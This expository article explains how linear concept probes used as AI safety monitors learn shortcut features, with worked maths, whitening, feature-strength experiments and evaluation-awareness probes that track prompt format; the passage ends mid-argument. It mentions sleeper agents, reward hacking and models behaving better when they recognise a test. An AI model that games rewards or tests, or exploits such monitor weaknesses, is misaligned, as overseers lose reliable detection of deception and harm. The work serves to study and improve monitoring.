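# Spurious Correlates and Shortcut Features in Concept Probes

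## What a concept probe measures and what counts as a shortcut

A concept probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal state as input and outputs the probability that a concept, such as truth, deception or harmful intent, is present. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network carries, and AI companies have begun to use them as alarms in deployed products. A probe can score almost perfectly in testing while responding to something that merely accompanied the concept in its training examples, such as the prompts' punctuation or topic. Researchers call such a feature a spurious correlate or a shortcut.

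### The linear probe and its scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, and for each token, the network holds a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them. This vector is the activation. Write h(x) for the activation at one chosen layer and token when the network processes the input x; for a verdict on a whole text, developers often average over the tokens. A linear probe then computes

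p(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h(x), and w·h(x) is the weighted sum of those entries. The number b shifts this sum, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a developer collects examples labelled 1 (concept present) or 0 (concept absent), runs them through the network and stores the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which averages −log p(x) over the positive examples and −log(1 − p(x)) over the negative ones. The network's weights stay fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they can take measurements at many places in a model at once without affecting it.

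The score depends on the activation only through w·h(x), its position along one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Anything that moves the activation along that direction raises the score, whether it is the concept, a question mark or a change of topic, and the output looks the same in each case.

Accuracy is the share of test examples whose scores fall on the correct side of a threshold, usually 0.5. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as one half. For example, if three positive examples score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. The positive example scores higher in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, so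 the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. A probe with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones, but its scores still carry information, since reversing the scores of a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 raises it to 0.9.

### Harmful requests that are all questions

Suppose a developer wants a probe for harmful requests. Harmfulness is the target concept, the property the probe is meant to detect. The developer collects 500 harmful requests from a forum, and all are questions ("How do I pick my neighbour's lock?"). The 500 harmless requests come from a writing assistant, and all are commands ("Write a poem about autumn"). Question form is a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but is not the target concept.

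In this dataset the labels "harmful" and "question" are the same list of ones and zeros, so training a harm probe and training a question probe are the same optimisation and produce the same w and b. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls such complete agreement between two candidate labels perfect aliasing. The fitted numbers may well be unique, but the training data don't determine whether the score measures harmfulness or whether the text is a question.

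Testing on examples set aside at random, as most developers do, does not help here. This is an in-distribution test, because the held-out examples come from the same forum and the same writing assistant as the training examples. Every harmful one is again a question, so a probe that responds only to question form scores 100%. To separate the two readings, the developer needs conflict cases, which are examples where the target concept and the suspected shortcut imply opposite labels. The last two rows of the table are conflict cases.

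| Request | Harmful? | Question? | Score if the probe tracks harm | Score if the probe tracks question form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | yes | yes | high | high |
| Write a poem about autumn. | no | no | low | low |
| Write an email that tricks someone out of a password. | yes | no | high | low |
| What is the capital of Peru? | no | yes | low | high |

Every conflict case is either harmful or a question, but not both. If a score ranks a pair of examples correctly for one label, it ranks them wrongly for the other, so the two AUROCs add up to one. Jayabahu derives this identity for truth probes, and it holds whenever each example has exactly one of the two labels. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.03 as a harm detector on the conflict cases, it has an AUROC of 0.97 as a question detector.

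A held-out distribution is test data from a source, format or situation absent from training, such as requests to a bank's chatbot. It is a harder test, but it may not contain conflict cases. If the bank's harmful requests are also mostly questions, the shortcut still works and the probe passes again. Complete aliasing is the extreme case. If 25 of the 500 harmful requests had been commands, only those 25 examples would have distinguished the two labels. Whether a probe uses them depends on how strongly the network encodes each feature.

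*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network easily sorts new pictures of the same kind, but does no better than guessing when the shapes move to other positions, because it learned location rather than shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) all solve the training data. Geirhos and colleagues observe that the distinction between the intended solution and the others exists only in the mind of the person who set the task.

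### Three failures that look alike

A probe can miss harmful requests after deployment for at least three reasons, each with a different remedy.

The concept may not be decodable, meaning that no probe of the chosen type can recover it from the activations. Perhaps the network never computes harmfulness, or encodes it in a form that no single direction captures, or computes it only at a later layer. Jayabahu gives an example of the last case. When Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had to infer a yes-or-no fact by comparing two quantities, a probe for that fact stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 at a later layer. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, consider this failure easy to spot because the probe scores badly from the start. That is true only if the training data are free of shortcuts. In the example of the questions and commands,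 the probe would score perfectly even if the network's activations contained no trace of harmfulness.

Alternatively, the concept is decodable but the probe tracks something else. The activations encode both harmfulness and question form, but training produced a direction that reflects question form, or a blend of the two. People call this failure a shortcut. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) states that deception probes should be able to detect deception, but in practice appear to learn spurious correlations.

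Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried to measure how accurate a probe can be using correlates alone. They worked with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars. For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, replacing the pictures of the object with pictures that lacked it but that the first probe had flagged as containing it. On the same balanced test set, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes averaged 74%. The two probes' directions were also similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with 0.44 for the directions of sink and toilet. Some of that similarity is expected, because the first probe selected training pictures for the second. The accuracy is stronger evidence, since it shows that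 a probe can reach 74% even when none of its positive examples contain the object. Still, the ordinary probes did capture part of their target. Pushing the network's activations along the dog direction raised its predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated classes. A probe can therefore respond to both an object and its correlates, and its accuracy alone doesn't show how much it relies on each.

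The remaining possibility is that the model itself relies on the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but not at the beach, and a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The detector had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there. In both cases, the network's own answers are wrong. In the harmful-request example, a language model with this problem would refuse questions and obey commands, whatever they ask for. A developer can check for this without a probe by giving the model the conflict cases and reading its replies. The model may correctly refuse the password email and name the capital of Peru even when a badly trained probe on its activations gets both wrong.

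Confusing these failures leads to false conclusions about models. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit always matches the answer the task calls for, so a truth probe trained only on ally conversations cannot distinguish the two (perfect aliasing). Its AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006, and someone who saw only this number might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. A second probe, trained on both ally and rival conversations, reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was decodable from them. The comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the second probe also had about twice as many training examples.

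### Where the doubts came from

Belinkov's (2021) critical review, *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to work from 2015 in which researchers predicted grammatical properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. Alain and Bengio applied the idea to every layer of an image classifier and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. But a good probe score does not require a trained network. In a handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random, passing the input through the layers lowered a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe with too many input features can overfit, which makes the measurement meaningless.

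*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that lets users choose the concept. A user interested in stripes gathers pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on the two sets, and keeps the vector perpendicular to the boundary, called the concept activation vector. Because even a randomly chosen set of pictures would produce a vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded concepts whose measured effect on the network's predictions was inconsistent. This screens out noise but not shortcuts, because grass that appears behind nearly every horse in the example set will appear there in all 500 runs. Concept vectors also readily pick up associations. When the researchers sorted pictures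 of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

Researchers had raised several objections to probing by the time of Belinkov's review. A probe's score depends on the probe, the network and the data used to train each of them, but researchers had often credited the result to the network alone. Some introduced control tasks, which estimate how much of a score a probe could get by memorising. Others removed a decodable property from the activations and found that the network sometimes performed its task nearly as well without it. Papers now routinely caution that a network may not use a property that can be decoded from its activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) repeats this caveat in its account of the method. Belinkov also noted that a dataset is an imperfect proxy for the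 task it represents, and that hardly anyone had studied how the composition of the probing dataset affects results. This mismatch between dataset and task is what allows a probe to learn shortcuts. A probe is a trained classifier, so the analysis by Geirhos and colleagues applies to it directly, with activations as the input instead of pixels.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that the problem got so little attention for so long because of confirmation bias. When an unsupervised method finds a direction in activation space, it has no name, so researchers have to examine it to find out what it represents. A supervised probe is named after its training labels, and few people check whether the name is right.

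### Monitors and evidence

Interest in the question has grown because probes are now used in practice. They need little extra computation, since the network already computes the activations. Anthropic proposed them early on for detecting "sleeper agents", models with a hidden dangerous behaviour that a trigger sets off. Its "defection probes" reached AUROCs above 0.99 after training on contrast pairs, which are two copies of an input that differ only in the attached answer or instruction. Here the input was the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", with the answer "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic to the model and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, with about 1% extra computation.

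Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They report that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones, and that harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble ordinary defensive work. A probe that responds to hacking vocabulary would therefore falsely flag defenders' requests. *SynthDeception* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that probes can detect deception and sabotage better than monitors that see only a model's actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), an audit of monitors for AI agents, cautions that a detector may not be identifying malicious content even if its AUROC is 0.998.

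Probes also serve as evidence about what goes on inside a model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) makes such a claim in its title. The company found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning reward by cheating on a task) and built probes to detect it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists "emotion probes" among the methods of its model welfare assessment. Shortcuts affect this use of probes differently from monitoring. A monitor that tracks a correlate may work for as long as the correlate occurs with the harm, and its operators can measure how often it errs. But when a probe is used to show that a model knows or represents something, and it tracks a correlate instead, its score is evidence about the correlate and doesn't support the claim. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors, two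 of them activation probes, and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

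## Why a linear probe prefers the stronger feature over the intended one

When two features both predict the labels, as harmfulness and question form do in the example above, many different weight vectors w classify the training data correctly, and the fitting procedure determines which one the developer gets. Standard procedures favour whichever feature moves the activations further, even if it isn't the intended one. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives this preference from the mathematics of logistic regression, the usual method for fitting w and b.

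### Large features need only small weights

To keep the algebra short, we write the labels as y = +1 (concept present) and y = −1 (concept absent), subtract the average activation from every example, and set b to zero. The margin of an example is y(w·h(x)). It is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly, and grows with the probe's confidence in the correct label. The cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which falls towards zero as m grows.

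Activations have thousands of entries, while probing datasets often contain only hundreds of examples, so some w usually separates the two classes without error. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found this for all 148 kinds of object in their study of an image classifier. Once w separates the classes, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so nothing stops the weights from growing. Developers therefore usually add a penalty τ‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and τ is a small positive number. As τ approaches zero, the direction of w approaches that of the max-margin solution, the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of at least 1:

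minimise ‖w‖² subject to y(w·h(x)) ≥ 1 for every training example

Gradient descent without a penalty ends up with weights that point in the same direction, but some other optimisers do not. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues report clearly different weights with Adam, which adapts its step size to each weight.

The preference comes from the demand for a short w. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the principal directions of the training activations (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix), and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along them. Dividing each activation's position along u_k by √λ_k gives a new coordinate z_k with variance 1. If the matching coefficient is v_k = √λ_k(u_k·w), the probe's score stays the same, w·h(x) = Σ v_k z_k, but the squared length becomes

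‖w‖² = Σ v_k²/λ_k

The z_k all have the same variance, so v_k measures how much direction k contributes to the score. For the same contribution, a direction with variance 25 adds only 1/25 as much to ‖w‖² as a direction with variance 1. Holstege and colleagues call this a simplicity bias because they define simple features as those with large variance. A probe with a fixed penalty has the same bias because its loss includes ‖w‖² multiplied by τ.

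In language models, the variance of activations differs greatly between directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that activations in an 8,192-dimensional space had an effective dimensionality below 200.

### A shortcut five times as large

Suppose the activation has two entries. The core feature, which encodes the target concept, is +1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The shortcut is +5 and −5. Both match the label throughout training, so every example has the margin w₁ + 5w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. The shortest w that makes this equal to 1 is

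w = (1, 5)/26

The core feature supplies 1/26 of the margin and the shortcut supplies 25/26. The shortcut is five times as large and receives five times the weight, so it contributes 25 times as much. When the two features conflict, with the core feature at +1 and the shortcut at −5, the score is 1/26 − 25/26 = −24/26, and the probe misclassifies the example.

A few training examples that break the pattern may not be enough to correct this. If the activation had only two entries, a single exception would be enough, because w = (1, 0) would be the shortest vector that classifies everything with the required margin. But in thousands of dimensions each example also has peculiarities that no other example shares, and the probe can use them to memorise the exceptions. If there are k exceptions, each with a peculiarity of size 5 in its own entry, and the ordinary examples have none, minimising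 ‖w‖² gives the core feature a weight of (1 + 4k)/(26 + 4k), the shortcut 5/(26 + 4k) and each peculiarity 10/(26 + 4k). A new conflict case, which has none of the memorised peculiarities, scores (4k − 24)/(26 + 4k), so the probe still misclassifies it when there are fewer than six exceptions.

| Exceptions in training | Core feature's share of an ordinary margin | Shortcut's share | Score of a new conflict case |
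|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | −0.92 |
| 1 | 17% | 83% | −0.67 |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 12 | 66% | 34% | +0.32 |

If the training data contains one exception, where the stronger feature and the intended one disagree, the probe classifies all its training data correctly but still gets new exceptions wrong. It takes seven exceptions in the training data for the probe to get new ones right, however many ordinary examples there are. If the peculiarities of individual examples have size 20 instead of 5, it takes 97.

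### Whitening

Whitening means replacing the activations with the coordinates z_k before fitting the probe. The penalty becomes Σ v_k², so a contribution of a given size to the score incurs the same penalty in every direction. The developer can do this without knowing whether a shortcut exists. Standardisation, the more familiar practice of scaling each activation entry to variance 1, does less because it keeps the correlations between entries.

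Holstege and colleagues first tried whitening on synthetic data. They generated 1,000 training examples with a core feature close to ±1, a shortcut close to ±5 that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and a varying number of noise entries. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time. The ordinary probe did worse as the number of noise entries grew, because it used them to fit the training examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label. After whitening, the probe was nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise entries than examples, and it remained far better than the ordinary probe when there were more.

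A theorem in the same paper gives the limiting weights for data of this kind. Let γ be the size of the shortcut, σ² the variance of the core feature around its mean (the shortcut has the same variance before scaling by γ), and ρ the correlation between the label and the shortcut's sign. The number of examples and the number of noise entries both go to infinity, with the noise entries more numerous by a fixed ratio. If the labels are balanced and ρ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the weights after whitening, expressed in the original coordinates, converge to

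core feature: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

shortcut: ρσ² / (γ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

The shortcut's size γ appears only in the denominator of its weight and cancels when the weight multiplies the feature, so a larger shortcut no longer has more influence. For the synthetic data, with γ = 5, σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.8, the core weight is 0.973 and the shortcut weight is 0.004. Ignoring noise, a typical conflict case scores 0.973 − 5 × 0.004, or about 0.95, and the probe classifies it correctly.

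According to the proof, this happens because the whitened training examples all have the same length and are nearly at right angles to each other when there are more dimensions than examples. One weight vector then gives every example a margin of exactly 1, and no shorter vector meets the constraints. In the original coordinates, the weight vector points along the difference between the two class means, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. Noise remains a problem when the number of noise entries is close to the number of examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training data, and dividing by that variance greatly inflates them. Holstege and colleagues therefore whiten with an adjusted estimate of the covariance.

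The requirement that ρ be below 1 matters for concept probes because their training data may contain no exceptions. Without exceptions, all the activations in the two-entry example lie on the line through (1, 5) and (−1, −5). Only one variance is nonzero, so whitening has nothing to equalise. It returns w = (1, 5)/26 again, and the conflict case still scores −24/26. Random variation around the two features does not solve the problem either. As ρ approaches 1 in the theorem's formulas, the contributions of the core feature and the shortcut both approach 1/(2 + σ²), so conflict cases score near zero and the probe classifies them at about chance.

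Whitening gives mixed results on real data. Holstege and colleagues tested it on three benchmarks with known shortcuts and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and shortcut the probe handles worst. The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in all but 240 of 4,795 training pictures. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy there by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over standardisation. It also helped significantly on CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, the only text benchmark, where the label is the logical relation between two sentences and the shortcut is a negation word. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, or that the task may need it.

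Whitening reduces the influence of all high-variance features, so it helps only if the shortcut is one of them. If the target concept is the stronger feature, the probe's usual preference for stronger features already helps the developer. Holstege and colleagues also fine-tuned each network on the benchmark task, including the shortcut, before probing it, whereas most safety probing uses a general-purpose language model that the developer usually hasn't fine-tuned for the task.

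A common alternative to logistic regression uses the difference between the class means as w, which requires no optimisation. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, recommends this method on the grounds that logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction to cancel out an unrelated feature that overlaps with it, even when the data contain no shortcut. However, the difference in means does not protect against a shortcut. In the worked example it points along (1, 5), just like the max-margin solution. If 10% of the examples were exceptions, it would point along (1, 4) and still misclassify conflict cases, because averaging gives each exception the same weight as any other example. In Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' experiments, ordinary probes became more accurate with more training data, but difference-in-means probes did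 not. *The Geometry of Truth* also describes a version corrected by the inverse covariance within each class, which closely resembles whitening, but applies it only when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Holstege and colleagues use it under a distribution shift, though in their synthetic data only the correlation between shortcut and label changes.

### Probes trained on false positives

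The max-margin argument predicts that ordinary probes will contain much of whatever accompanies their target. The experiment described above fits this prediction. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes on false positives, with no pictures of the target object, and these probes were only seven percentage points less accurate than normal ones.

Pictures generated to maximize the normal car probe's response contained vegetation and stretches of road. These features largely disappeared when the researchers subtracted from the probe's direction the part it shared with the false-positive probe. Pasting the objects onto random backgrounds cut the normal probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%, where chance is 50%. Part of this drop may come from the oddness of the composite pictures. Even probes trained to respond to the object's own region of the picture fell slightly on them, from 63% to 59%.

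The mean cosine similarity of 0.62 between the two kinds of probe is harder to interpret, partly because one probe selected the other's training pictures. It is also a poor guide to how often the two probes classify an input the same way, because cosine similarity counts every dimension equally, including those in which the activations barely vary and which hardly affect a probe's scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, instead weight the dimensions by the covariance of the test data, which amounts to correlating the two probes' scores. They trained truth probes on one dataset of language-model activations, tested them on another, and compared each with a probe trained on the second dataset. The weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC. Plain cosine similarity explained 44%, and only 6% in a set of general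 text-classification tasks.

Much of this should carry over to language models. Their activations also have far more dimensions than most probing datasets have examples. A developer could repeat the procedure with text by collecting harmless messages that a harm probe flags and training a second probe on them. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) argues mathematically that learning a probe that uses no spuriously correlated feature is difficult on a fixed text encoder, such as the language model BERT. The image results do not transfer as exact figures, because they come from one layer of one network and from objects with a definite place in a picture, whereas harmful intent has no outline that a researcher could cut out and paste onto a new background.

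### Feature strength in language models

Researchers tested this directly on text using Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model from Alibaba. They chose 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and true or false claims. They trained classifiers on data in which two features were completely aliased. For example, one class contained only Spanish code and the other only English prose. They then tested the classifiers on conflict cases, which in this example were Spanish prose and English code. A language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes. Of the possible feature pairs, 663 could be combined in this way, and the researchers trained on each pair in both orientations (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose).

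To score a contest between features A and B, they took the classifier's log-odds in favour of A's label, log(p/(1 − p)), and averaged them over the two kinds of conflict case. A positive result means that the classifier follows A. They then looked for a single number per feature, its strength s, such that

average log-odds for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Feature strengths work like chess ratings, where the gap between two players predicts the result. To test this, the researchers left out one pair of features at a time, estimated the strengths from all the other pairs, and predicted which feature would win. For linear probes on activations averaged over the passage, the predictions were right for 96.5% of pairs. When feature A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 99.7% of cases.

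A probe's feature strength depends mostly on how far the feature moves the average activation, in line with the max-margin argument. Suppose feature A shifts the activation by a vector +d_A or −d_A depending on its value, and feature B by +d_B or −d_B. In the aliased training data the class means are d_A + d_B and −(d_A + d_B), and a strongly regularised probe points roughly from one to the other. In a conflict case the activation is d_A − d_B, so the score is proportional to

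(d_A + d_B)·(d_A − d_B) = ‖d_A‖² − ‖d_B‖²

The feature with the longer vector determines the sign, even if the two vectors overlap. With lengths of 1 and 5, the difference of the squared lengths is 1 − 25 = −24, which is the numerator in the worked example. Unsupervised methods, which look for prominent directions without labels, can make a related error.

Among the strongest features were the passage's language and "leetspeak", the replacement of letters with digits. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest, which is a problem for safety monitoring. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom at every layer. The probes' ranking of features was almost identical in four other models, including the much larger Qwen3-32B. The closest of the 37 features to sentiment (positive or negative feeling)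 is emotional tone, which contrasts emotional wording with neutral wording. These experiments therefore do not show how a truth probe would treat a dataset in which the true statements are also the cheerful ones.

Fine-tuned classifiers, which are trained by adjusting the whole network's weights to output the label, behaved differently. Strength still predicted 92.4% of the winning features, but the classifiers' ranking of features agreed only moderately with the probes' ranking, and the size of the activation difference explained it less well. When the prompt named the intended feature, fine-tuned classifiers usually moved towards it, while the passage-averaged probes barely changed. Making the losing feature more blatant, for instance by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, shifted fine-tuned classifiers by 3.7 units of log-odds on average and probes by 0.22. This change altered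 the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests. Fine-tuning was less predictable, however. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40% of the training runs produced a classifier that gave the same answer to nearly every input.

The researchers left most of the execution to AI tools and did not review the code in detail. They estimated an 80% or so chance that the overall picture is right, and thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. The probe results closely match the algebra, which is a reason to trust them more than the comparison with fine-tuning.

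They also tried to break the aliasing by adding counterexamples labelled according to the weaker feature. As in the worked example, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their share of the data. In another test, they added all of one kind of conflict case to the training data, such as all the Spanish prose, and held out the other kind. The classifier then got the held-out kind right in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger by more than about 12.7 units of log-odds, and most of these failures involved lying and other safety-relevant behaviours.

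## Probes that respond to prompt format and dataset source

The researchers who ranked the 37 features aliased their training data on purpose. Developers do the same by accident when they take positive examples from one dataset and negative examples from another. This has happened with probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it.

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recount in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Asking a model whether it is being tested alerts it to the test, and probes seemed to avoid this problem.

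### The claim that models know when they are being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built their main probe from 203 contrast pairs, each made of a question such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference in mean activations between the two sides of the pairs gave one direction per layer. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto the layer's direction and averaged the results.

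Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a benchmark of what models know about themselves. Half of the prompts are labeled "testing" and half "deployment", meaning real use. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23, which they had chosen from 80 layers for its score on these same prompts. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and random directions at that layer 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation and was not exploiting spurious correlations. The probe also classified most prompts in three of four datasets of deception tests as tests. They inferred from this that such tests already look artificial to models.

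Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same 203 pairs and the same SAD prompts to 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. This distance grew roughly as a fixed power of model size (a power law), and they proposed using the trend to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. They left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because their scores didn't follow the trend, and suggested that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family, and the power law no longer held. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 for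 the smallest model to 0.586 for the largest.

The original results already gave reason for caution. Nguyen and colleagues' probe misclassified some real users' maths questions as tests, such as a request to find the least common values in a list. They also trained a probe on simple true-or-false statements unrelated to testing, and it separated the SAD prompts almost as well as the main probe, with an AUROC of 0.795. In Chaudhary and colleagues' study, one model's score dropped substantially when they replaced its default chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's.

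### Separating the purpose of a prompt from its format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether apparent evaluation awareness is only a response to prompt format. Studies of evaluation awareness usually compare benchmark questions with chat messages, so a prompt's purpose (evaluation or deployment) is confounded with its format (benchmark or casual). Devbunova separated the two by using all four combinations, including evaluation prompts in casual format and deployment prompts in benchmark format.

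The benchmark tests came from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The examples of casual use were the first messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT. The casual tests were the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. To create real requests in benchmark format, Devbunova had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, select ShareGPT messages that could plausibly become benchmark items and rewrite them as four-option questions or structured word problems. Devbunova instructed it to keep the original task and not to mention evaluation.

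Length was a potential shortcut because the median benchmark question had 248 characters and the median ShareGPT message had only 113. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The matching covered only these two cells; the rewritten requests were slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

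Some rewrites contained answers that DeepSeek-V3 had filled in. The probe flagged 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. The answers had made the format effect look smaller, presumably because real benchmark questions come without answers.

The standard probe was a logistic regression on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It was trained only on benchmark tests and casual use, while the paired probe was trained on all four cells. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

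| Cell | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual tests | MuTual, opening lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Casual use | ShareGPT, first messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe correctly classified 98.8% of the tests and 100% of the casual messages in the two cells used for training, an average of 99.4%. Devbunova held out no examples from these cells, on the grounds that probes trivially reach nearly 100% on this contrast. On the two conflict cells, the probe correctly classified 0% of the casual tests and 5.5% of the rewritten requests, an average of 2.75%. Scored as a detector of benchmark format, it was right on 97.25% of the conflict cases.

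Tone does not explain this result. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the casual messages in a formal, academic style but without a benchmark template, the probe flagged almost none of them.

The experiment shows that the standard probe responds to format. It is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the labels record where a text came from, which the text itself may not reveal. A user's request reformatted as a four-option question looks like an exam question, and an opening line of benchmark dialogue shown without its question doesn't look like a test. A probe that perfectly tracked the model's belief about being tested might therefore also score badly on both conflict cells. Devbunova calls the MuTual lines an approximation and does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

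There is some evidence that the model itself relies on format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked open models to classify Devbunova's prompts as evaluation or deployment. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, had an AUROC of 0.644 on a set of chat transcripts but only 0.491 on the crossed data. It correctly labelled over 90% of the benchmark tests but almost none of the real requests in benchmark format. On those requests, the standard probe largely agreed with the model's own answers. The best model tested on the crossed data reached only 0.622.

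### What paired training shows

The paired probe reduced the false positive rate on rewritten requests from 94.5% to 7.2% and identified every casual test. Its accuracy averaged 97.8% across the four cells. Devbunova concluded that a probe can learn the underlying concept once format no longer predicts the label.

However, the test data were a random 20% of the same four cells. This was an in-distribution test, and every source still had only one label. All MuTual lines were tests, for instance, and all of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites were deployment. A probe can exploit this without any feature for evaluation. Let g be 1 for prompts in benchmark format, m be 1 for MuTual lines and r be 1 for rewrites by DeepSeek-V3, with each of them 0 otherwise. Consider the score

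2g + 2m − 2r − 1

- Benchmark tests score 2 − 1 = +1.
- Casual tests score 2 − 1 = +1.
- Casual use scores −1.
- Real requests in benchmark format score 2 − 2 − 1 = −1.

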